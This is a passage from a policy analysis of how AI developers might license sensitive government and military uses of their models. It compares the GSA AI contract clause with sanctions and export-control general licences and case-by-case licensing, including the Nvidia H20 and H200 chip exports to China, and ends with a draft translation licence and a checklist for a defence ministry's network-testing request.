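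GSA withdrew most of this in its 17 June revision. The revised clause deals with protecting government data in large language models. It drops the any-lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals, and limits the government's licence to the purposes and scope of the contract (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). An agency that had bought a document-search tool could no longer claim a right to use it for any lawful purpose. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower licence but asked GSA to clarify the clause's scope and fix duties that developers of open-weight models could not meet.

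GSA issued the final text in late September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a departure from the agency's regulations that operates as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Where the clause applies, it still overrides any conflicting supplier policies, terms of service or click-through agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

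The effect on a supplier's use restrictions depends on whether they conflict with the clause. A term that forbade customers to run benchmarks on a model would conflict, because the clause gives the government the right to run its own automated tests. A ban on using the model to select targets probably would not, since the duties in the clause mostly concern data, testing and notice. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes since June and does not mention a return of the any-lawful-purpose licence. A supplier's ban on particular uses should therefore still apply, unless the agency and the supplier agree on a contract whose stated purpose includes the banned use.

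The final text also requires suppliers to report within seven days any material change that weakens a model's guardrails or behavioural constraints. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, notes that the seven days run from when the supplier identifies the change, so the agency gets no advance warning. Still, civilian buyers now want to know when safeguards weaken, whereas the Pentagon complained that Anthropic's safeguards were too strict.

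The government could still put some pressure on suppliers. The clause requires them to make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, sees a little room for an official to coerce a supplier, though less than in the earlier drafts. The clause does not settle the Pentagon's own contracts, which were the subject of Hegseth's directive in January.

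### Gaps in the law

The main argument for a fixed ban is that the law has not caught up with what AI can do. When Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms, he pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. This mattered less when nobody had time to read so many records, but a model can combine them into an account of where each person goes and whom they meet, and every step may be legal. The law restricts autonomous weapons even less. No American statute forbids them, and the Pentagon's directive on them calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard the department can rewrite by itself.

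Defenders of the any-lawful-use clause can reply that Congress should fill such gaps. Officials who choose weapons and surveillance methods are accountable to elected leaders and the courts, while a company's executives answer to its board. If a company thinks the law on data purchases is too weak, it can lobby for a stronger one like anyone else.

But a company's ban is not legislation, because it covers only the company's own product and the government can still buy from a rival. The Pentagon had an agreement with OpenAI on the day Anthropic's deadline passed. The complaint about unelected companies would be much stronger if every developer of leading models imposed the same ban, because the government would then have no other supplier and the ban would work like a regulation that nobody voted for. The complaint is weakest in the case that actually arose, where one supplier refused and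 others accepted. For the same reason, Anthropic's ban did little to stop the Pentagon from doing the forbidden things with another company's model.

### Vague edges

Supporters of bans value their clarity, but bans are unclear in borderline cases. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an order is autonomous and could kill, but few people have it in mind when they worry about lethal autonomous warfare. An agency that translates a million intercepted foreign messages will collect some written by Americans, and nobody has said how many would make this mass surveillance. Somebody has to decide such cases, and if the developer decides them one at a time, it is in effect issuing specific licences, an approach that the official who spoke to Axios called unworkable.

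What counts as "lawful" is also sometimes unclear, as the phone-records programme showed. Replacing a ban with an any-lawful-use clause leaves the agency's lawyers, rather than the developer's staff, to decide the doubtful cases. The lawyers know more about the operation but also have a stake in the answer.

A developer can settle some cases in advance by drafting its rules carefully. It could exempt missile defence from its ban on autonomous weapons, and could define mass surveillance by the number of people tracked or by whether a court has approved the tracking. Such additions make the rules longer and easier to argue about, but they all still apply to every customer, unlike a private ruling for one ministry.

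### Operations that might fail

The D.C. Circuit's majority gave most weight to a different danger, which Katsas described as "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important military operations to fail. A commander who has built a plan around a model cannot easily replace it during the operation.

This objection applies more to safeguards than to contracts. A filter or a trained refusal can stop a model in the middle of an operation, whereas a contractual ban only gives the developer a claim afterwards or a reason to end the contract. A developer could keep a ban on autonomous weapons in the contract and still supply a model tuned not to refuse ordinary military work, much as Anthropic built Claude Gov for intelligence agencies. The customer would then face few unexpected refusals, but the developer would have to rely on the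 customer to report honestly, which is hard to check on a classified network.

Testing can reduce the danger further. GSA's clause lets agencies run their own benchmarks on a system in the form their staff use, and it requires suppliers to make reasonable efforts to give them at least 30 days with a major model's successor before withdrawing the old one. A military buyer with similar rights could test the tasks that worried it and find refusals before an operation depended on those tasks. The system could still refuse requests that nobody had thought to test, and a fast procedure for emergency approvals would be more useful for those.

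Anthropic's argument about weapons also concerns failed operations. If AI is too unreliable to choose targets alone, a model that never refuses may cause a disaster by attacking the wrong people. The majority is concerned about a system that stops when it should act, while Anthropic is concerned about one that acts when it should not. Which failure is worse depends on the task, but a single rule for all lawful uses treats translating a manual the same way as firing a weapon.

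### How firmly a ban holds

A rule without exceptions is hard to weaken gradually because there is no earlier waiver to cite. Once a developer grants a waiver for one operation, an official who asks for another can reasonably say that the developer has already accepted the principle. Anthropic kept its two bans through an ultimatum, a blacklisting and, by its own account, billions of dollars in lost business. That is better evidence that a company can keep such a rule than any published promise.

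Still, it held only the last two limits of a once longer list, and OpenAI and Google had already dropped their earlier ones. A developer that refuses to waive a ban for one customer can still remove it for everyone by publishing a new policy. A ban in a signed contract is somewhat firmer because the developer needs the customer's agreement to change it, but the customer will often be glad to loosen a restriction on itself.

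Anthropic's reasons for its two bans also differ in how long they are likely to last. The company objects to autonomous weapons because AI is not yet reliable enough, and that objection weakens as models improve. A review date and a reliability test that both sides accept would fit that reason better than a permanent ban, and might have given the Pentagon something to agree to. Its objection to mass surveillance is that it violates people's rights, and a more accurate model would only make the surveillance more effective.

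## Pre-approved categories in sanctions and export control

General licences from trade-control agencies contain far more terms than an any-lawful-use clause does. A developer that wants to pre-approve some sensitive uses can learn from the agencies' drafting and mistakes.

These licences work in much the same way in every system. Officials study a kind of transaction, decide who may carry it out and on what conditions, and publish the text. Firms that decide they qualify proceed without asking permission. They keep records, and may face a penalty if they judged wrongly. Officials later amend or withdraw the licence.

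### General licences for sanctions

OFAC tends to write general licences for situations that would otherwise bring it many similar applications. Its *Selected General Licenses Issued* includes licences for personal remittances and airport operations involving Ansarallah, the Yemeni movement also known as the Houthis. Others let firms wind down their dealings with a newly sanctioned company, so a single licence can cover hundreds of customers with contracts under way.

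In early 2026 OFAC opened part of the Venezuelan oil trade in this way. The licence is one of several on Venezuela, and its main clauses settle five things:

- **Who may use it.** The permission is for "established" US entities, according to a client memorandum from the law firm Paul Weiss (2026).
- **What they may do.** They may buy, sell and transport Venezuelan oil.
- **What remains forbidden.** JD Supra's *OFAC Authorizes Transactions Involving Venezuelan Origin Oil* lists dealings with North Korea, Cuba and companies that they control or share a joint venture with, as well as any use of a sanctioned ship.
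- **What they must report.** A firm that sells the oil to a country other than the United States must send OFAC a detailed report within ten days of the first sale, and every 90 days while sales continue.
- **How long it lasts.** It has no end date. OFAC's parallel licences for Russian and Iranian oil covered only cargoes already on ships by a set date, and the Iranian one has expired.

Licences for related trades can have different terms. Bracewell's *Venezuela Sanctions General License Practical Guide* (2026) shows that any person, American or not, may use the licence for selling US diluents, the light oils that thin Venezuela's heavy crude so that it flows. A trader who qualifies to sell diluent to Venezuela may still not qualify to buy the oil it is mixed with.

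A firm that relies on a general licence bears the risk of misjudging whether its transaction qualifies. American sanctions law imposes strict liability, as Mondaq's *OFAC General vs Specific Licenses Explained* points out, so a firm can break it without meaning to. If an oil buyer turns out to have a hidden Cuban partner, the licence never covered the sale, however carefully the seller checked, though that care may affect whether OFAC penalises the seller.

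OFAC often amends its licences, adding a letter to the number each time. In April 2026 it announced *Issuance of Amended Russia-related General License and Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which brought licence 13, on certain administrative transactions, to version 13Q after more than a dozen earlier replacements. Licence 5 covers a bond issued by Venezuela's state oil company. Since October 2019, each new version has postponed the date on which the permission begins, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Issues New General Licenses Authorizing Broad PdVSA Transactions*. Version 5V set that date at 5 May 2026, leaving bondholders unable to use the permission for more than six years.

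Users therefore have to check OFAC's website, where new licences appear on the day of issue. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, publishes them much later. By the time OFAC (2026) published Venezuela licences 47 to 50 there on 7 May, it had already superseded three of the four.

### American licence exceptions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its equivalent of a general licence is a licence exception, which BIS's *License Exceptions* defines as an authorisation to export, under stated conditions, items that would otherwise need a licence. Each exception has a three-letter code, such as RPL for replacement parts or GOV for governments.

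An exporter using a licence exception must meet the terms of that exception and the restrictions that apply to all exceptions. The eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* listed two dozen of these restrictions in July 2026. Some rule out every exception, for example when a party to the deal is on the Unverified List, a register of foreign firms that BIS has been unable to check. Others leave only a few available. For example, an exporter of equipment for secretly intercepting communications can use an exception only if the equipment is going to a US government agency for official use.

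Because BIS lists the common limits in one place, it does not have to repeat them in each new exception. Anthropic's Universal Usage Standards have a similar role in its usage policy. But BIS has added so many exceptions that an exporter may have to read several sections to learn whether one shipment qualifies.

BIS can also suspend or revoke any exception without notice to protect national security or foreign policy. It can stop a shipment at any stage and order a ship to unload the goods at any port of call. It can require a particular exporter to notify it before using an exception, without changing the rules for others. An AI developer could do the same with a customer it had begun to doubt.

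### The UK's open general export licence

British exporters of dual-use goods must usually register before using an open general licence. The Export Control Joint Unit's *Open General Export Licence (Export of Dual-Use items)* (2026), in force since 25 June, is a short example of how the parts of a general licence work together.

Paragraph 1 permits exports of the items in one schedule to the destinations in another. The destinations include the EU, the United States, Japan and, for the first time under a licence of this kind, Singapore, South Korea, Chile and Uruguay. The items are everything on the main dual-use control list, with some exceptions. Several more items, including equipment for intercepting mobile phones and software for controlling hacking tools, are excluded for the newly added countries but not for the EU or the United States. This let officials approve exports of most goods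 to the new destinations without approving all of them.

Paragraph 4 withdraws the permission in certain cases, most of which depend on what the exporter knows. The licence does not apply if the government has told the exporter that the goods may be for a prohibited use, such as chemical weapons, or if the exporter is aware of such a use. It also does not apply if the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use, unless it has made all reasonable enquiries and is satisfied that the goods will not be used that way. This is more lenient than the strict liability of American sanctions, because an exporter that investigates properly and is deceived keeps its protection under this clause. An exporter also cannot use the licence if it knows that the goods will go straight on to a country outside the list, unless another licence covers the onward journey.

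Paragraph 5 requires exporters to cite the licence on their shipping documents and customs declarations, keep records, and tell the government about sales of particularly sensitive items to five of the listed countries. If an inspection finds problems, officials can send a warning letter with a deadline for fixing them, and an exporter that does not fix them may temporarily lose the licence.

Paragraph 6 requires an exporter to register online before first using the licence, giving its name and the address where it keeps its records. The exporter does not have to justify any particular sale. Registration gives officials a list of users whom they can inspect, warn or suspend individually. Registering takes little effort, since existing registrations carry over to new versions of the licence. A suspended exporter can still apply for individual licences, and can use other open licences unless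 officials have suspended its use of those too.

Paragraph 7 leaves every other legal requirement in place, so an exporter of classified equipment still needs security clearance for it. The licence has no expiry date, but the government can vary or revoke it at any time.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 BIS tried to write general licences for advanced AI. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips anywhere in the world, and created a new control on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced models. Open-weight models were exempt. BIS then carved out exceptions for trade it considered low-risk. Three were new:

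| Exception | What it allowed | Main limit | What the buyer or exporter had to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) | Chips for companies based in the US and 18 partner countries, and some exports of model weights | No passing chips to outsiders, or renting them out to train the most advanced models | One signed certificate from each buyer, which went to BIS for very large buyers |
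| Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | Chips for private firms that develop, make or store such chips | No use for training AI models | Regular accounts of the chips entering and leaving each site |
| Low Processing Performance (LPP) | Small quantities of chips for most other countries | A yearly cap on computing power for each buyer | A certificate from the buyer that it was still under the cap |

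BIS capped LPP shipments to each buyer at 26.9 million units a year of "total processing performance", its measure of a chip's computing power. The control covered chips rated at 4,800 or more, so a buyer could receive about 5,600 chips a year at that rating, or fewer stronger ones. The cap applied to purchases from all sellers combined. Sellers could not see what others had shipped, so BIS relied on buyers to count their purchases honestly.

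The eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* required a seller to check first where the buyer was located and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. A data-centre company in France with a Brazilian parent would not have qualified. The buyer then signed the certificate once, after which the seller only had to mark each shipment as an AIA shipment. The conditions for model weights were different. A company based in a listed country could send weights to its facilities in most of the world if the buildings met certain security guidelines. BIS worried about theft in particular, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once, whereas diverting chips means moving physical objects.

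These exceptions never came into use as planned. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS had called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule remained legally in effect in the meantime, although its requirements had stopped working in practice. It also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Once officials stopped enforcing the controls, the exceptions to them served no purpose, but companies still had to guess which controls remained. An older licence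 requirement, for chips going to companies with headquarters in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, was in the same paragraph of the regulations as the suspended worldwide one. BIS had to confirm that the older requirement still applied, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule removed the licence exceptions AIA and LPP and the control on model weights, but kept the exception ACM, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but pre-approves exports for companies headquartered in the United States if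 the exporter files reports. This pre-approved category is much simpler than the Diffusion Rule's three exceptions.

Model weights no longer have a published category, though the government has other ways to control access to models. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected to reactivate Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after getting the Commerce Department's permission. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a broader system of de facto licensing for AI models under a framework that the administration had not made public by mid-October, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The terms of a general licence have to be public, because people must read them to know whether they qualify.

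### How general licences go wrong

Users may put themselves in the wrong category. They have to interpret technical codes, trace who owns their customers, and notice when officials have replaced a licence's text. The licensor may not discover a mistake until long afterwards, whereas an official reviewing an application could catch it before anything left the country. Clear drafting helps, but an exporter may still not know who secretly owns the buyer.

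Officials may also draw the category too narrowly and then have to process many applications that they approve almost automatically. The British government expects the 2026 dual-use licence to save exporters more than 500 individual applications a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*. Most of the saving presumably comes from sales to the newly added countries that officials had been approving anyway. The Diffusion Rule's list of partner countries was similarly narrow. It included only ten of the EU's 27 members, and Morrison Foerster mentions protests from allies as well as industry.

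A category that is too wide is harder to notice because nobody has to apply. Before November 2026, the American chip controls depended mainly on where the chips went and who owned the company receiving them, so a Chinese company could rent computing power from a data centre in another country without receiving any chips. The new rule requires a licence when the exporter knows that a data centre will supply significant computing power to such companies. AIA had already partly addressed this by making buyers promise not to rent out chips for training the most advanced models. In AI, a category defined by customer type could fail in the same way if an approved ministry let a contractor or an allied force use its account.

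Heavy liability can also cancel much of the convenience of a general licence. A cautious firm that is almost sure it qualifies may still want written approval, particularly if its bank asks for proof. OFAC's policy, in the text reproduced by FindLaw, is not to grant a specific licence for a transaction that a general licence already covers. This limits unnecessary applications, but it leaves the firm to rely on a lawyer's opinion instead of OFAC's. If that opinion is expensive or doubtful, the firm may drop a lawful transaction. A licensor can reduce this effect by answering questions publicly, as OFAC does in its FAQs, or by treating honest mistakes more leniently.

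### A draft licence for translation

The draft below would cover the defence ministry's translation request, and is meant for a developer that otherwise forbids military use. It follows the structure of the UK licence and adds an expiry date and some protection for honest mistakes.

An AI developer could adapt the pre-approved categories used in sanctions and export control by issuing a general licence for translation by defence ministries. A ministry could use the models listed on the developer's website to translate text and recorded speech that it lawfully holds. The licence would not cover searching, ranking or analysing the results, use by contractors or other governments, or private communications of more than 100 people in any calendar month unless those people have agreed. It would also exclude material that the ministry knows it will use to select targets for attack, or has grounds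 to suspect it will, unless reasonable enquiries have removed the suspicion. The ministry would have to register its name, a responsible official and the kinds of material it expects to translate, and could begin as soon as it had registered. Every six months it would have to report the languages and the approximate number of pages. If it discovered a use outside the licence, it would have to stop that use and tell the developer within ten days, and the developer would not end its access for an honest mistake reported in time. The rest of the usage policy would still apply, and the model's safeguards would not change. The licence would run from 1 January to 31 December 2027, and existing registrations would carry over if the developer renewed it. The developer could amend the licence on 30 days' notice and suspend a ministry at once on evidence of a breach.

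The limit of 100 people is arbitrary, but it separates a captured archive of official papers from a mass of intercepted messages, and two officials counting the same files would usually agree. A ministry with a good reason to exceed the limit could apply for a specific licence. The definition of translation matters because a model that translates a million pages can also pick out the ten most interesting, which is intelligence analysis.

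The targeting exclusion is the hardest to apply. A translator who starts on a captured notebook may not know that it gives the position of an artillery battery. The licence covers the ministry while it has no reason to suspect this, but once somebody proposes to use the page to plan a strike, further translation for that purpose needs separate permission. Some armed forces would find this unworkable during a battle. The developer could drop the exclusion and accept that some translations will help to select targets, or keep it and offer a fast route to a specific licence.

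## Case-by-case approval in export licensing

A general licence leaves out the hard cases, which someone has to decide one at a time. American firms that export dual-use goods submit these cases to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025. Its procedure is older and more detailed than any AI company's.

### One application, step by step

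Suppose an American firm wants to sell a five-axis milling machine to a car-parts factory in Vietnam. The machine can cut engine parts, but it can also cut parts for missiles or uranium centrifuges, so the sale needs a licence. The firm files an electronic application giving the machine's control code, quantity and price. It also names every party from the buyer to the final user and says what the factory will make.

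The review period starts when BIS staff register the application by entering it in the licensing system. If the application is incomplete and BIS cannot reach the exporter, BIS returns it unregistered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then has nine days for a first look. It can ask for more information, correct the control code, reply that the sale needs no licence, approve it, give notice that it intends to refuse, or refer the case to other departments. Its *Review of license applications by BIS and other government agencies and departments* requires officials to consider the item, its use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence, and to decide without other departments where they can. BIS would probably still refer the milling machine application to the Defense and State departments, and to the Energy Department because of the centrifuges.

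Each department independently recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A department has ten days to point out missing information and 30 days to make its recommendation. If it misses the 30-day deadline, BIS assumes it has no objection.

When departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints, makes the decision and does not have to follow the majority. A department that still objects has five days to appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the President. BIS must resolve every application, or refer it to the President, within 90 calendar days of registration.

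The 90-day limit excludes time when the exporter is supplying missing information or has agreed to a delay, when American officials are visiting the factory, and when the US government is seeking assurances from the buyer's government. An application can therefore be six months old and still within the limit. If BIS exceeds the limit, the exporter still has to wait for a decision.

BIS can approve an application, deny it or return it without action, often because the sale needed no licence or the paperwork was incomplete. Before denying an application, it must send the exporter a letter giving the legal basis, as much of its reasoning as national security allows, and any changes that would make it reconsider. The exporter has 20 days to respond and can later appeal within the Commerce Department. Challenging a denial in court is much harder than challenging a refusal by OFAC, because Congress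 exempted export licensing from the usual grounds of judicial review.

An approval usually lasts four years and covers only the parties, items and quantities in the application. Officials can add conditions, such as a ban on resale, access for inspectors or a report on delivery, and the exporter must pass these on in writing to whoever has to comply with them. Departments often agree to an approval only because of such conditions. Officials at the reviewing departments told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS answered that those conditions were redundant or conflicted with its standard terms. That may be true, but a department that recommended approval because of a condition would want to be consulted before BIS removed it.

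### Waiting times

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025 and 60 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, which compares this favourably with the 90-day benchmark. In fiscal 2023, BIS took 38 days on average, processed nearly 38,000 applications and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Most of the rest were returned, and outright denials are rare. By 2025, BIS was processing about a fifth fewer applications and taking over 60% longer on average.

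The delays began early in the second Trump administration. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025) reported that BIS put applications on hold in February 2025 and hoped to return to normal as political appointees arrived. Later that year, a 43-day government shutdown slowed every department involved. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to sell chips even to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK.

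In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), whose members trade with China, some companies reported applications that had been pending for one to two years. More than half of respondents said BIS used to decide comparable cases in one to three months. Only 30% thought BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent, compared with 47% for other export control agencies.

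These firms have an interest in faster licences, but their answers do not contradict the official average. That average covers only the applications BIS finished during the year, so one pending since early 2025 does not affect it until BIS makes a decision. The average can therefore look good while the longest-pending cases get older. A developer that wants to know how its own reviewers are performing should also publish the number and age of its open requests.

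The British equivalent is the standard individual export licence, which lets one exporter send a stated quantity of goods to a named recipient, usually for two years. The Export Control Joint Unit consults the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence, and a refused exporter has 28 days to appeal. The government aims to decide 70% of applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60. The 60-day target is about 84 calendar days, close to the American limit, but the 20-day target is much more useful to an ordinary applicant because it means a simple case should take about four weeks. In its annual report on strategic export controls for 2025, the UK government called that year's conditions for its licensing system "particularly demanding".

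OFAC has no deadline for deciding applications for specific licences under its sanctions. An applicant describes the parties and the transaction in writing, and OFAC may ask the State Department whether the deal fits American foreign policy. OFAC says publicly only that the time depends on the complexity of the case, the consultation it needs and the number of similar applications waiting. Lawyers commonly warn clients to expect months. For a firm with a contract to sign, a delay that long can have the same effect as a refusal, but the firm gets no reasons and has nothing to appeal.

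### From the H20 to the H200

Sales of AI chips to China have been a major test of American case-by-case licensing. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to stay just below the limits in the export rules, so that the company could sell it in China without a licence. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed one. The company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

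BIS lists this restriction among its achievements for 2025. But as Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts, the government changed course after three months and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. The government granted licences in August, when Nvidia agreed to hand over 15% of its revenue from the Chinese sales. The arrangement looked legally doubtful, since the export control statute forbids fees for considering a licence application. It also made little money, because Beijing discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip.

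The H200 is a much stronger chip. For years BIS reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless the applicant showed a good reason for approval. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, BIS replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for exporters that meet certain security, testing and production criteria.

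An exporter had to show that its Chinese sales would not reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) lists two further conditions. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, including screening of its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, each chip has to enter the United States for testing before going to China, and the government charges a 25% tariff on entry.

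By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved sales of 879,868 chips in 21 applications, counting both Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the two companies had asked to sell. Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) gives some of the approved numbers: 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military.

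Few of these chips reached China quickly. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was partly because China also licensed imports case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing allowed the first deliveries that August, but that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

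Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, and BIS still considers H200 sales case by case. Congress is close to removing that discretion for the next generation of chips, called Blackwell. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders have agreed to add a measure to the annual defence bill that would bar such sales for at least 18 months.

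### Discretion, lobbying and predictability

The President had already decided to allow chip sales to China when BIS made its 21 decisions. Officials could still ask whether Alibaba was a suitable buyer and how many chips it should get, but they could not easily conclude that China should have none. This is a common weakness of case-by-case review, because the presumption reviewers start from often matters more than anything in the file. The Entity List, BIS's register of foreign companies that need a licence for most American goods, is another example. According to BIS, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for sales to listed companies, most of them for the chipmaker SMIC and the telecoms firm Huawei. BIS calls this "rubber-stamping", and says it granted 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The periods differ in length, but not by nearly enough to explain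 the gap. The licence requirement stayed in place, but BIS started refusing applications.

The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three anonymous sources who said that Kessler also pressed staff to speed up approvals in the H200 cases, two of whom said that he sometimes ordered approval over the objections of other departments (as reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). BIS defends its approach by pointing to the January rule, which it says added significant national security requirements, and Nvidia says that the review took more than half a year and allowed only limited volumes. Both sides could be right, since an official can speed up a process that is still slow. If the accounts are accurate, however, the appeal route did not work as intended. An objecting department can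 take a case as far as the President, but it has little reason to do so when the President has already announced the policy.

Lobbying is easier to document. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spent months pressing for H200 sales before the government allowed them. Companies also lobby over general licences, and the chip industry fought the AI Diffusion Rule. But a specific licence benefits only its recipient, and with two sellers and a handful of very large buyers, each decision was worth a great deal to a few people who could reach the officials in charge. An AI company that reviews applications faces the same pressure when its largest customer calls the chief executive about one that the safety team wants to refuse.

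Case-by-case approval can also be unpredictable. In nine months the US government went from requiring no licence for the H20, to requiring one but granting none, to granting licences in exchange for a share of revenue, to planning to allow sales of a stronger chip. Neither Nvidia nor its customers could plan around these changes. The uncertainty gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to invest in domestic chips, which Beijing encouraged them to do.

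Congress tried to limit this freedom early on. In January a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill requiring licences for certain chips, despite opposition from within the White House (Roll Call, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also lost some control over its own rules. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announces the November rule on rented computing power and states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. An exporter trying to predict the next change would have to follow several institutions in Washington.

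A general licence for H200s would not necessarily have been better, because any exporter who met its terms could have shipped, possibly to buyers whose orders reviewers cut or rejected. A rule that set the total number of chips and the excluded buyers in advance, with officials checking each order against it, would have kept most of the benefit of review and left lobbyists less to influence.

### What reviewers can find out

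Individual review lets officials learn who the user is, set conditions for that user, and refuse a licence before the export takes place. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) could publish the names and numbers in November only because Nvidia and AMD had to give them to BIS.

Case-by-case approval depends on the application being true, and the applicant nearly always knows more than the reviewer. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the Commerce Department cleared a Beijing firm called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers, although its office was empty and it had ties to a blacklisted company. A visit to the office might have raised immediate doubts. The House committee also says that some of Nvidia's requests relied on possible fronts for chip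 smuggling.

BIS rarely makes such visits before it issues a licence. In fiscal 2025 its staff completed 54 checks beforehand, roughly one for every 560 applications it processes in a year, and 1,786 after shipment. Checking after shipment makes some sense for a milling machine, which is bolted to a floor and can be found again. It is less useful for something the buyer can consume or copy, such as advice from an AI model.

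GAO found that the data systems do not give the other reviewing departments easy access to all the relevant information about whether the parties to a sale are legitimate. BIS receives applications on an unclassified system, while the other departments review them on a classified one. A Defense official may therefore judge a buyer without seeing a report that Commerce already has.

Review also covers only exporters who apply for a licence. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through shell companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, more careful review of applications for China would not have stopped them. Stricter review can even be counterproductive, because it delays honest exporters but not those who evade the licensing system.

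### The ministry's network test

An AI developer has the same difficulty when it reviews the defence ministry's request to search the ministry's own networks for flaws. The ministry knows what it plans to do with the results, but the developer mostly has to rely on what the ministry says. The best questions are therefore ones whose answers the developer can check independently, and the best conditions limit the damage if an answer is false.

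The ministry might want twelve staff to use the model for three months to find flaws and to prove that an attacker could exploit them.

| What the developer should ask | How it can check | Condition it could set |
|---|---|---|
| Which networks, and who owns them? | Ask the ministry to place a code of the developer's choosing on each network | The model can connect only to the listed addresses |
| Who will run the tests? | Confirm the staff list through an office whose contact details the developer found itself | Named accounts only, with no contractors unless the licence is amended |
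| How far will the tests go? | Read the test plan | Exploits run on isolated copies, and a named official approves each run on a live system |
| What happens to flaws in commercial products? | Ask for the disclosure policy and past examples | The ministry tells the manufacturer within 30 days |
| Who can see what the model did? | Inspect a sample log | The ministry keeps full logs for a year and lets an agreed inspector read them |

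The question about commercial products matters most. If the model finds a flaw in the ministry's routers, every other network with the same routers has that flaw too, including those of foreign governments. A ministry with an offensive cyber unit might prefer to keep the flaw secret. The tests would then have produced a weapon, even though they were lawful and run on the ministry's own equipment. The developer cannot know the ministry's intentions, but it can require disclosure, and an inspector could check the logs for flaws the ministry found and never reported.

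The developer's staff may have no right to read the logs on a classified network, but a security-cleared inspector whom both sides accept could do so. If the ministry refuses that too, the developer would have to rely on the conditions built into the system, such as the list of addresses, and could reasonably approve the search for flaws but not the exploits.

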